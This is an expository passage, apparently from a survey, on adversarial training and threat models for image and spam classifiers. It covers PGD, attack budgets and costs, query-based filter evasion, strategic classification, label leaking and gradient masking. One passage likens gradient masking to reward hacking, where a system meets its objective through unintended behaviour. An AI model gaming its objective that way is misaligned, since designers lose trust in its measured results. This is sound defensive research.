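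In this case a single step of 0.1 would have found the same point. The extra steps matter when the gradient changes along the way. If both gradient signs were negative at (0.56, 0.44), the second step would give (0.50, 0.38), and the projection would move that to (0.50, 0.40). A one-step attack would still go to (0.60, 0.40), because it uses only the gradient at the start.

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 attack steps of size 0.01 with a limit of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, whose colour values run from 0 to 255, they used 7 steps of size 2 with a limit of 8. They considered one random start per update enough, since each image gets a new one each time it reappears in training. Seven attack steps and one parameter update require eight gradient computations where ordinary training requires one, so training on CIFAR-10 takes roughly eight times as much computation.

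### Ignoring the attacker's reaction

Step 4 holds the altered images fixed, even though the worst changes depend on the network. In the 2011 email game, the same shortcut gave the provider the wrong gradient. Here it is justified if the attacker maximizes exactly the loss that the network minimizes.

Write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss on one image and $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}g(\theta,\delta)$ for its worst case. A small change in $\theta$ affects $\phi$ directly, and also indirectly by moving the worst $\delta$. But at the worst $\delta$ the attacker has already made every improvement available, so a small further movement within the permitted set has no first-order effect on the loss. The indirect effect therefore disappears. Danskin's theorem makes this precise: if $\delta^*$ is the only maximizer,

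$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

A simple check uses the loss $-w(x+\delta)$ with $x=1$, $w=2$ and $|\delta|\le 0.1$. The worst $\delta$ is −0.1, which gives a loss of −1.8. With $\delta$ fixed at that value, raising $w$ lowers the loss by 0.9 per unit. Recomputing the worst $\delta$ as $w$ changes gives the same rate, because it remains −0.1 for every positive $w$.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues worried that their network could not learn how the attacker would react to new parameters, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. They tried attacks whose reaction the network could learn, such as small rotations of the image towards the gradient, but these improved accuracy less. By Danskin's theorem, anticipating the reaction gains a network nothing to first order when the attack is exactly the worst one. But a single step on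 a neural network rarely finds the exact worst change, so the theorem doesn't show whether anticipating the reaction would have helped them.

The theorem requires the permitted set to be closed and bounded, which a limit on each pixel ensures. It also requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters to vary continuously, which is harder to satisfy because common network components have kinks. A rectified linear unit, for example, outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so it has a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that these kinks are harmless in practice because training almost never lands exactly on one.

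A bigger problem is that PGD may find only a local maximum. They handle this by applying the theorem to a smaller region in which that local maximum is the highest point. The update then lowers the worst loss within that region, but the loss may rise in parts of the permitted set that PGD didn't search.

They also state as a corollary that moving against the gradient at any worst change lowers the worst-case loss. This can fail when several changes are equally bad. Suppose two changes give losses of $1+\theta$ and $1-\theta$, which both equal 1 at $\theta=0$. Moving against the gradient of the first loss to, say, $\theta=-0.1$ lowers that loss to 0.9 but raises the other, and so the worst-case loss, to 1.1. The case for the method therefore rests partly on experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

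### The results of 2017

On MNIST, the network classified 98.8% of unaltered test digits correctly. Its accuracy under attack depended on how hard the attacker searched:

| Attack on the MNIST network, limit 0.3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One gradient sign step | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

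The network's accuracy against the best possible attacker is at most 89.3%, because a stronger attack might find errors that this one missed. To see how much a longer search might find, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients of the loss. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist.

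The MNIST network shows that gradient-based attacks can miss adversarial examples. When the limit was on straight-line distance instead of the change to each pixel, PGD failed to find adversarial examples, even at distances large enough to change which digit a person would see. An attack that used only the network's predictions, without gradients, found many. The network's first layer probably explains this. It used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so they acted as brightness thresholds. Thresholding removes most small changes to digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but it also hides the gradient from the attacker.

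CIFAR-10 was much harder. The table compares two networks, the wider of which has ten times as many filters in most layers. The attack is PGD with 20 steps and a limit of 8 out of 255.

| Training and network | Unaltered images | Under attack | Loss on training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 92.7% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Ordinary, wide | 95.2% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
| PGD, narrow | 79.4% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
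| PGD, wide | 87.3% | 45.8% | 0.022 |

The last column gives the loss on the training images, which for PGD training are the attacked ones. For the wide network, PGD training raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight percentage points.

Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust networks need to be larger, because a boundary that keeps a whole region around each image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images. Their smallest MNIST networks learned the digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. On CIFAR-10, widening the network reduced the loss on attacked training images from 1.11 to 0.022, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 98% for the correct label. Yet accuracy on attacked test images rose by only 2.1 points. The wide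 network had almost solved the min-max problem for its training images, so its errors on attacked test images came mostly from a failure to generalize.

Later work made large gains by adding data. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same limit, against a stronger set of attacks, and about 94% on unaltered images. They used much larger networks and a very large number of synthetic training images. They projected that accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90% with this approach, and considered further large gains from scale alone impractical. They estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some permitted changes make the original subject of an image unclear.

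### Inheritance and rediscovery

By 2011, spam researchers had used simulated attackers, a min-max objective and the rule for computing its gradient. The early deep learning papers contain no sign of this work. Szegedy and colleagues cited 13 works, none on spam. The closest precedent they named was hard-negative mining, a technique from computer vision that retrains a model on the examples it gets most wrong.

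For logistic regression, Goodfellow and colleagues derived the same penalty on the sum of absolute weights that El Ghaoui's slides had contained in 2002, though they cited no work on spam filtering or robust optimization. Huang and colleagues, who also cited no spam research, proved for themselves that the gradient of the loss at the worst change is the gradient of the worst-case loss. Teo and colleagues had relied on that rule in 2007, and Brückner and Scheffer had cited Danskin for it.

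Proving a known result again without mentioning that it is known is good evidence of rediscovery, although a missing citation doesn't prove that nobody had read the earlier work.

The influence of robust optimization is easier to trace. *Understanding Adversarial Training* cites the textbook by Ben-Tal and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues trace their objective to Wald and credit decades of work on robust optimization outside deep learning. The robust spam filters drew on the same mathematics, so they would resemble the neural network methods even if neither had influenced the other.

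Mądry and colleagues also note that adversarial machine learning predates the widespread use of deep networks, citing both Dalvi and colleagues and Globerson and Roweis. In this note, they acknowledge the earlier work but take no method from it. The note appears in a version revised in 2019, which cites papers from 2018, so it can't be used to establish what they had read when they first published in June 2017.

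*Wild Patterns*, by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, argues that deep learning researchers independently rediscovered much that security researchers already knew. One of its examples is the iterative attack with projected gradients, which Biggio and Roli had used against other classifiers. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a detector of malicious PDF files succeeded only 0.025% of the time, and suggested that the detector's non-linear classifier made it robust. Biggio, Roli and colleagues wondered what would happen if the attack were designed for a non-linear classifier. They adapted their earlier method for attacking linear spam filters by following the gradient, and it fooled both non-linear SVMs and neural networks.

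Biggio and Roli have a stake in this argument, since their own 2013 paper is among the work they consider overlooked. They describe that paper and the one by Szegedy and colleagues as parallel discoveries. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that causes an error, while Biggio and colleagues fixed a limit on the size of the change and looked for the most confident error within it. The inner maximization in adversarial training takes the second form.

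Biggio and Roli also describe the 2004 filter as iteratively retrained on simulated attacks, and call this "not very different" from adversarial training. The comparison fits the repeated game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated better than it fits their main method, which corrected the filter once for a predicted disguise. The work of Globerson and Roweis and of Teo and colleagues is a closer precedent because it alternated between finding the worst permitted change and adjusting the classifier.

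On this evidence, deep learning researchers took the min-max objective from robust optimization and rediscovered how to use it against an attacker. They needed their own method of searching for the worst change because the spam researchers' exact methods depended on linear classifiers. The 2017 objective does not include the 2004 filter's most distinctive idea, which was to work out which disguises would be worthwhile for a spammer.

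## Threat models: attack costs, budgets and permitted sets

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The accuracy under attack that Mądry and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 holds for an attacker who wants the network to make any error, knows the whole network, and can change each colour value only by up to a fixed amount. Dalvi and colleagues had limited their spammer with costs instead of a fixed budget, and the choice between the two can change which attacks a defence should prepare for.

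### Goal, knowledge and capability

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts attacks on learning systems by three properties. Influence is whether the attacker corrupts the training data or only probes the trained system. Specificity is how narrow the attacker's aim is, from getting one particular message accepted to getting any message accepted. The security violation is the kind of harm done. An integrity attack gets something malicious accepted, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. *Wild Patterns* regroups these properties under the attacker's goal and capability, and adds the attacker's knowledge.

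| | Spammer facing an email filter | Attacker in the 2017 image training |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get spam delivered | Cause any wrong label on any image |
| Knowledge | Whatever experience and test messages reveal | The whole network, including its weights |
| Capability | Rewrite the message, as long as it still does its job | Change each pixel by at most ε |

Most spammers want an integrity violation, in which spam gets past the filter, but some attackers want to block legitimate mail. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) attacked the SpamBayes spam filter by sending it messages stuffed with dictionary words. Once the filter had trained on these messages as spam, it treated every word in them as a sign of spam and began to block legitimate mail. The victim might then turn the filter off and see the spammer's advertisements. A dishonest business could use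 the same attack to stop a competitor from receiving orders by email. Assuming that the attacker wants legitimate mail blocked is not too pessimistic in such cases.

Attackers rarely know everything about a system, but they always know something. *Wild Patterns* points out that someone attacking a malware detector must at least know whether it examines a program's code or its behaviour, because inserting code that never runs has no effect on a detector that only watches behaviour. Huang, Joseph and colleagues recommend following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic secrecy. They generally assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, but not necessarily the training data.

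The application also limits an attacker's capability. A spammer controls the text of a message completely, but not its arrival time or the information that mail servers add along the way. A filter can therefore rely more on features that the spammer can't alter.

### Finding a cheap disguise by trial and error

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew the filter's probabilities. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and asked what an attacker could achieve just by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. The attacker has an ideal spam message $x^a$ and wants to find a message that passes at close to the lowest possible cost, where the cost of sending $x$ instead of $x^a$ is

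$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|$$

Here $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. The attacker doesn't need to learn the whole filter. The question is whether the number of test messages, or queries, can stay polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size.

Linear filters whose features can take any value are easy to attack. The lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. To find that feature, the attacker first turns a blocked message into a passing one, one feature at a time. The feature whose change reverses the decision must have a non-zero weight, and finding it takes at most one query per feature. The attacker then measures the other weights against this one by changing each feature until the decision reverses. The number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.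 Lowd and Meek proved that a polynomial number of queries is enough to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost, for any ε the attacker chooses.

If each feature only records whether a word is present, the problem is harder. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete. But if every change has the same cost, an attacker can still find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes:

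1. Start with a legitimate message that passes, and count every difference from the ideal spam as a change.
2. Undo each change that the message can do without and still pass.
3. Look for two changes that a single different change could replace, and make the swap if the message still passes.
4. Repeat until neither step shortens the list.

If the attacker's message still had more than twice as many changes as the best disguise, some change in the best disguise would be worth more than two of the attacker's changes combined, so the attacker could have made another swap.

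Lowd and Meek tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, also called logistic regression. The simulated spammer could change only words from one of three lists. The table gives medians over the successful runs.

| Words available | Filter | Words changed | Cost relative to the cheapest disguise | Queries |
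|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

No disguise cost more than 1.5 times the minimum, well below the proven limit of 2. The spammer failed to find a first word that mattered in 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy, and the medians exclude these runs. When the attack worked, the maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because it had more large weights, so a few words could change the score a lot.

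*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that the attacker doesn't need to learn the weights. Its method works whenever the blocked messages or the passing ones form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Linear filters are a special case. The attacker keeps a lower bound, which is a cost below which the filter blocks everything, and an upper bound, which is the cost of some message known to pass. Each round tests a cost between the two and moves one bound there. If the bounds start at 1 and 16, five rounds bring them within 10% of each other. A round can take several queries, but the total stays polynomial, and for linear filters one version needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method.

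A median of 261,000 test messages for one disguise is a lot, but Lowd and Meek expected spammers who knew more about email to need far fewer. They left open whether the knowledge would still be useful after the provider retrained the filter. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, treat queries as a separate cost because each one means sending real mail. Their spammer has a limited number of queries and a maximum cost for the disguise. If the best disguise found exceeds that maximum, the spammer sends the original message. Keeping a filter secret can therefore deter attackers, even if it can't stop them, by adding the cost of the search to that of the disguise.

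### Prices, budgets and lists

A threat model also has to limit the attacker's changes, since otherwise the attacker could replace the whole message. It can assign a cost to each change, so that the attacker won't make changes whose total cost exceeds the payoff. It can set a budget, which allows changes at no cost up to a fixed limit. Or it can list the allowed transformations, such as replacing words with synonyms or rotating an image slightly.

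Lists of permitted changes are useful because the numerical size of a change can be a poor guide to how much it alters the meaning. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel may alter thousands of pixel values, some by a large amount, without changing what it shows. In text, replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes under Lowd and Meek's cost, since one word is removed and another added. Li and Vorobeychik grouped interchangeable words and spellings and allowed swaps within a group at no cost. On a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, this greatly reduced the cost of evading a filter, and larger groups reduced it further, so a designer who ignores such substitutions will overestimate the filter's security.

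The same experiments revealed a problem with keeping only the most informative words in a filter, which engineers often do to prevent overfitting. The best number of words was higher when Li and Vorobeychik simulated attacks than when they did not. If a filter looks for only a few words, a spammer can easily find substitutes that it ignores.

Attack costs can also define a permitted set of changes. Nelson and colleagues allow a cost of zero for changing features that the attacker doesn't care about and an infinite cost for changing features that must stay the same. For a spammer, changing the link to the shop might have a very high cost, and changing the greeting a cost near zero.

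### When a price and a budget give the same attack

Take a spam message that the filter blocks and whose cheapest successful disguise costs 3.

| Payoff | What the spammer does | Budget in training | What the filter prepares for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Does not disguise the message | 4 | A disguise that never comes |
| 5 | Disguises it and nets 2 | 2 | No successful disguise |

With a payoff of 2 and a budget of 4, training adjusts the filter to stop an attack that nobody would make, which may cause it to block more legitimate mail. With a payoff of 5 and a budget of 2, training treats the message as safe from attack, and the spam gets through.

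A budget equal to the payoff would have been right both times. This holds in general if the spammer cares only whether the message passes, because the spammer then attacks exactly when some successful disguise costs less than the payoff. A designer can therefore correctly predict which messages get through by putting every disguise that costs less than the payoff into the permitted set.

But payoffs differ between messages. Suppose one message advertises pills and is worth 2 to its sender, while another contains a fake invoice and is worth 5. If the cheapest disguise costs 3 for both, a budget above 3 is too cautious for the first message, and a budget below 3 misses the disguised version of the second. The designer would need a separate budget for each kind of spam, and would have to estimate the payoffs after all to set them.

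Even with the right budget, a simulated attacker that maximizes a surrogate loss may alter a message more than the spammer would, since the spammer stops at the lowest-cost change that gets past the filter.

The comparison is more complicated when the attacker's gain rises gradually, as the loss does in neural network training. Let $g(\delta)$ be the gain from a change $\delta$ and $c(\delta)$ its size. The two attackers solve

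$$\max_\delta\ g(\delta)-\lambda\,c(\delta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\delta\ g(\delta)\ \text{ subject to }\ c(\delta)\le\varepsilon$$

where $\lambda$ is the price per unit. Whatever change the attacker makes at a given price, a budget of the same size leads to an equally good attack. Any better change within that budget would also have been better at that price.

The reverse can fail when one word's effect depends on the others, as it can in a neural network. Suppose one added word lowers a message's score by 1 but three together lower it by 6. A spammer with a budget of one word adds that word. At a price of λ per word, one word nets 1 − λ and three words net 6 − 3λ. The spammer adds three words if λ is below 2 and none if λ is above 2, so no price makes the spammer add exactly one.

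A single price also corresponds to different budgets for different inputs. Suppose a change of size $r$ raises the loss by $4\sqrt r$ on one image and by $2\sqrt r$ on another. At a price of 1 per unit, the best change has size 4 on the first image and size 1 on the second. A budget of 4 for both images gives the same attack on the first, but on the second it allows a change four times as large as the best one at that price.

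Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, observed this difference in image networks. They trained networks on images changed to maximize the loss minus λ times the straight-line distance moved. The more confident the network was in the correct answer, the larger the change, and images it already got confidently wrong hardly changed. PGD, which has a budget, changed all images by about the same amount. They then tested the networks on kinds of attack not used in training, after tuning the methods to have similar accuracy on ordinary images. Against these attacks, their networks' accuracy was on average 5.9% higher than the best comparable methods' on CIFAR-10, and 3.2% higher on a set of larger photographs.

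Their penalty doesn't represent anyone's real costs. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) had also replaced a budget with a penalty, because if the loss is smooth and the penalty is high enough, the inner maximization has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. Penalties thus came back into adversarial training as a way to make it work better, without a theory of what an attacker would find worthwhile.

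### Small limits and real attackers

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a situation where the rules apply. A rough outline is enough, but the paper calls such an analysis "the bare minimum".

A limit of 8 out of 255 per pixel is hard to justify by this standard. It fits an attacker who can adjust every pixel precisely, needs the adjustment to be almost invisible, and can't use a different picture. Spammers who attacked image filters didn't need their changes to be invisible. *Wild Patterns* recounts how they began in 2005 to put their text inside pictures, where text filters couldn't read it. When providers responded with software that extracts text from images, spammers covered the pictures with random patterns. Anyone could see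 the patterns, but people could still read the advertisement. Similarly, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign instead of altering it subtly.

One argument for small limits is that they serve as a test rather than a description of real attackers. It is easy to check whether an image stays within the limit, laboratories can compare defences under the same conditions, and the correct label is rarely in doubt. Real attackers can usually make small changes too, so a network that fails the test is also vulnerable to attackers who know enough about it.

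Passing the test is less informative. Azizmalayeri and Rohban note that adversarially trained networks resist mainly the changes in their permitted set and do very badly against others. A good score under a small limit may therefore indicate little about security, even if it is the right measure of progress on the narrower problem of resisting changes within that limit. *Wild Patterns* recommends testing classifiers against attacks of increasing strength, because the classifier that is most accurate without an attack may become the least accurate as attacks get stronger.

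### Households that buy books

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) returns to costs in a setting where the people being classified aren't criminals. It begins with a finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school selected students by the number of books at home, parents could fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

Their game has the classifier's designer commit first. An applicant with features $x$ then chooses new features $x'$ to maximize

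$$f(x')-c(x,x')$$

where $f$ is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected applicant will change only if the cost is below 2. This is the payoff rule of the 2004 filter, although Hardt and colleagues describe the earlier game as zero-sum, which it was not. They differ from it in letting good applicants respond too. The designer wants to classify people by their original features, and when a good student gets in, both sides gain.

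For some cost functions, the designer's best reply is simple. Suppose each book costs 0.02, getting rid of books earns nothing, admission is worth 2.00 to a family, and the school wants to admit children from homes with more than 50 books. The school should require 150. A family with 60 books will buy another 90 for 1.80 and get in. A family with 50 would have to spend the full 2.00 that admission is worth, so it won't buy any. The school makes no mistakes, but suitable families with fewer than 150 books have to buy some they don't need.

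The same reasoning works whenever the cost is separable, meaning that it has the form

$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\;c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}$$

Let $s$ be the smallest value of $c_2$ among the feature combinations that the classifier accepts. A combination with this value is within budget for everyone with $c_1(x) > s-2$, and no accepted combination is within budget for anyone else. Only $s$ affects who gets in, however complicated the published rule is, so the designer has to choose just one number. Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal classifier from labeled examples, even if the true distinction between good and bad applicants is itself too complex to learn efficiently.

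Other costs make the problem much harder. Hardt and colleagues proved that getting very close to the best classifier is NP-hard in general, using an example in which every change costs either 1.5 or 2.5. The payoff is 2, so the costs only determine which changes are worthwhile, and the difficulty would remain if a permitted set replaced them. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to local optima, which are classifiers that no small adjustment would improve. No algorithm can always find one in polynomial time unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal, which most theorists believe is false.

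Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They chose 15 features and gave each a rough cost based on the revenue a spammer would lose. Removing a link, removing a phone number and gaining followers each had a coefficient of 1, and adding words had a coefficient of 0.1. They trained the classifier on a distorted version of these costs and gave the simulated spammer an additional penalty that was left out of training, so that theSPAMMER in the test would differ from the one assumed in training. The classifier still did better than a linear SVM, even when spammers could make only small changes. A designer may therefore not need very accurate costs, although the spammers in this test were simulated and responded rationally.

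Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, treat strategic applicants and adversarial attacks as examples of data that change in response to the classifier. They point out that a designer who knows the response well enough to simulate it can retrain as often as necessary without releasing a model. A good estimate of attackers' costs makes this possible.

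### Costs in tables of data

Fraud detectors and credit models usually work with tables whose columns are features such as age, income or account balance. A single limit on the size of changes makes little sense for this data, because the columns have different units and some are much harder to alter than others. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) bases its threat models on both the cost of a change to the attacker and the value of a successful attack.

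Later work on tabular data has also tried to make simulated attacks realistic. *CaFA* (2025), a system by Ben-Tov and colleagues, first works out which values can occur together in a database. It then uses a version of PGD to search for damaging changes, keeping both the number of altered columns and the size of the changes small, and moves the result to a row that satisfies the database's rules. This last step matters because a row in which a customer's account is older than the customer, for example, might fool a classifier, but nobody could submit it. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that CaFA produced more feasible successful attacks than earlier methods, while changing fewer features by smaller amounts. CaFA's costs measure only how much the attacker has to change, and don't include a payoff that would determine when the attacker should give up.

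### Opponents with aims of their own

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, took the opposite approach. They kept the usual limit on each pixel and changed the attacker's goal. In standard adversarial training, the attacker gains from every error. Theirs has a utility $u(y,y')$ for making the network label an image of class $y$ as $y'$, and chooses the permitted change with the highest utility:

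$$\delta_u=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ u\big(y,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Someone who tampers with road signs may gain from turning "stop" into "yield" but nothing from turning "no left turn" into "right turn only". A seller in an online market wants a product to look more expensive.

The designer may not know the utility exactly, so training uses a set $U$ of plausible ones and prepares for the worst:

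$$\min_f\ \max_{u\in U}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(y,f(x+\delta_u)\big)\big]$$

If $U$ contains every possible utility, training against the most harmful opponent in $U$ is ordinary adversarial training, because that opponent gains from every error. If $U$ contains only an opponent who gains from nothing, and so never attacks, it is training without an attacker. Each aim the designer can rule out makes $U$ smaller.

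Ehrenberg and colleagues tested two broad assumptions about what the opponent wants, using CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are all animals or vehicles. The first is that the opponent wants confusions within a category, such as a dog labeled as a cat, which people are less likely to notice. The second is that the opponent wants confusions between categories, such as a dog labeled as a truck. The table gives the accuracy of one type of network, in percent.

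| Trained against | Unaltered images | Attacks within a category | Attacks between categories | Attacks aiming for any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Any error | 79.8 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| Confusion within a category | 78.9 | 52.5 | – | 40.7 |
| Confusion between categories | 85.1 | – | 73.4 | 33.4 |

When the defender knew that the attacker wanted to cause confusion between categories, accuracy rose by 6.0 points under that attack and by 5.3 points on unaltered images. Knowing that the attacker wanted to cause confusion within a category helped less. Ordinary adversarial attacks already tend to produce that kind of error, so the standard method already defended against nearly the same attacker.

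On a collection of road signs, training against confusion between signs of the same type gave 61.7% accuracy under attacks aiming for any error, compared with 53.9% for standard training with the same type of network, even though standard training is designed for those attacks. In theory, perfect training against those attacks would give the highest possible accuracy under them, so standard training must have stopped well short of the best solution.

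More detailed knowledge of the attacker brought larger gains. When the attacker had a single target label for each class and the designer knew them all, accuracy rose by at least 6 points on average, and by up to 10 against the weaker opponents. But when the attacker would accept any error, the network trained to resist confusion between categories fell 12.1 points behind standard training. Ehrenberg and colleagues tried to reduce the risk of a wrong guess by sometimes training against a random opponent instead of the expected one. Against the worst single-target opponent, though, even a network trained entirely against random opponents was less accurate than one with standard adversarial training.

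## Weak simulated attacks and retraining that cycles

Training against a simulated attacker works only if the simulated attack is close to the best one available and repeated retraining converges, and either condition can fail.

Mądry and colleagues tested the first assumption by training their wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways, with the usual limit of 8 out of 255 per colour value. The table gives the network's accuracy.

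| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On one-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The second network was nearly perfect against the one-step attack used in its training, but under PGD it was even less accurate than the network with ordinary training. It was also more accurate on images altered by the one-step attack than on unaltered ones, so the attack was somehow making the images easier to classify.

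### Attacks that give away the answer

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had already reported this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and called it label leaking. The one-step attack uses the correct label to compute the gradient and then moves every pixel up or down by ε. This adds a simple pattern that depends on the label, so a network can learn to recognize the label from the pattern. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label or took several steps. The MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained in 2014 had also leaked 79 labels out of 10,000, but nobody noticed because the attack caused many more errors than that.

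*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even with attacks that do not use the correct label. It suggests that one-step training changes the loss around each image, so a small move along the gradient can lower the loss instead of raising it.

Training on attacks made without the true label did not make networks robust either. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on one-step attacks that aimed for the class the network rated least likely. With a limit of 8, its accuracy under that attack was 74.5%, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary network. Under a multi-step version of the attack, the figures were 3.0% and 1.8%. Training on multi-step attacks did not help, and they suspected that it would require much larger networks. Their introduction begins by citing the 2004 spam filter paper, which Goodfellow's 2014 paper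 had not mentioned.

### Networks that weaken the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a network can achieve a low loss on one-step attacks in two ways. It can become robust, so that no permitted change raises the loss much, or its loss can curve so sharply near each image that the gradient there points the attack in a useless direction. Training does not favour the robust solution because the loss is low either way.

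Suppose an image has a single pixel, and let $\delta$ be the change to it as a fraction of the limit, so that $\delta$ runs from −1 to 1. The loss is

$$L(\delta)=0.2-0.1\,\delta+1.4\,\delta^2+1.5\,\delta^3$$

At $\delta=0$ the slope is −0.1, so the one-step attack moves the pixel to $\delta=-1$. The loss there is 0.2, the same as before the attack, while at $\delta=1$ it is 3.0. An attack that took several small steps from the original image would not reach that loss either, because it would stop at a local maximum of about 0.44. If the same attack started from a random point, it would find the loss of 3.0 just under half the time, which is one reason to run PGD from several random starts.

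Researchers call this gradient masking. Damaging changes exist, but the network's gradients are little help in finding them. Tramèr and colleagues measured it on the ImageNet network from 2016. On an ordinary network, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found, compared with only 7% on the adversarially trained network. That network's gradients were larger on average, so the attack failed because they pointed the wrong way, not because they were too small.

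Attacks computed on a different, undefended network were more effective, giving the trained network an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for attacks computed on the trained network itself. The same study made the comparison with reward hacking, in which a system meets its formal objective through behaviour its designers did not intend. To address the problem, the study added attacks computed on other, fixed networks to the training data, since the network being trained cannot weaken those attacks.

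### Sudden collapse during training

One-step attacks remained attractive because they are cheap. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on them in 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for PGD training with the same speed-ups. The results depended heavily on where the attack started and how far it moved:

| Training attack, limit 8/255 | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
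|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 0.0% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.7% |

In the failure called catastrophic overfitting, a network becomes fairly robust early in training and then loses nearly all its robustness within one epoch (one pass through the training data).

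*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked one such collapse. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under the one-step attack, so the one-step attack had been an adequate substitute. At the collapse, the gradients at neighbouring points were no longer aligned, and the linear approximation behind the one-step attack no longer worked.

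Wong and colleagues thought random starting points helped by making the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD and then pushing every pixel to one end of its permitted range, which removed that variety. Training on these attacks gave 50.6% accuracy, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. They concluded that a random start helps because it makes the total change smaller on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate for smaller changes. Shortening the step from 8/255 to 7/255, with no randomness, worked about as well.

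Random starts did not prevent a collapse to 0% accuracy when the limit was 10/255. Penalizing disagreement between nearby gradients prevented the collapse even at larger limits. The cause is still in dispute. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes the collapse to the restricted directions of one-step attacks and compares their effect to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer.

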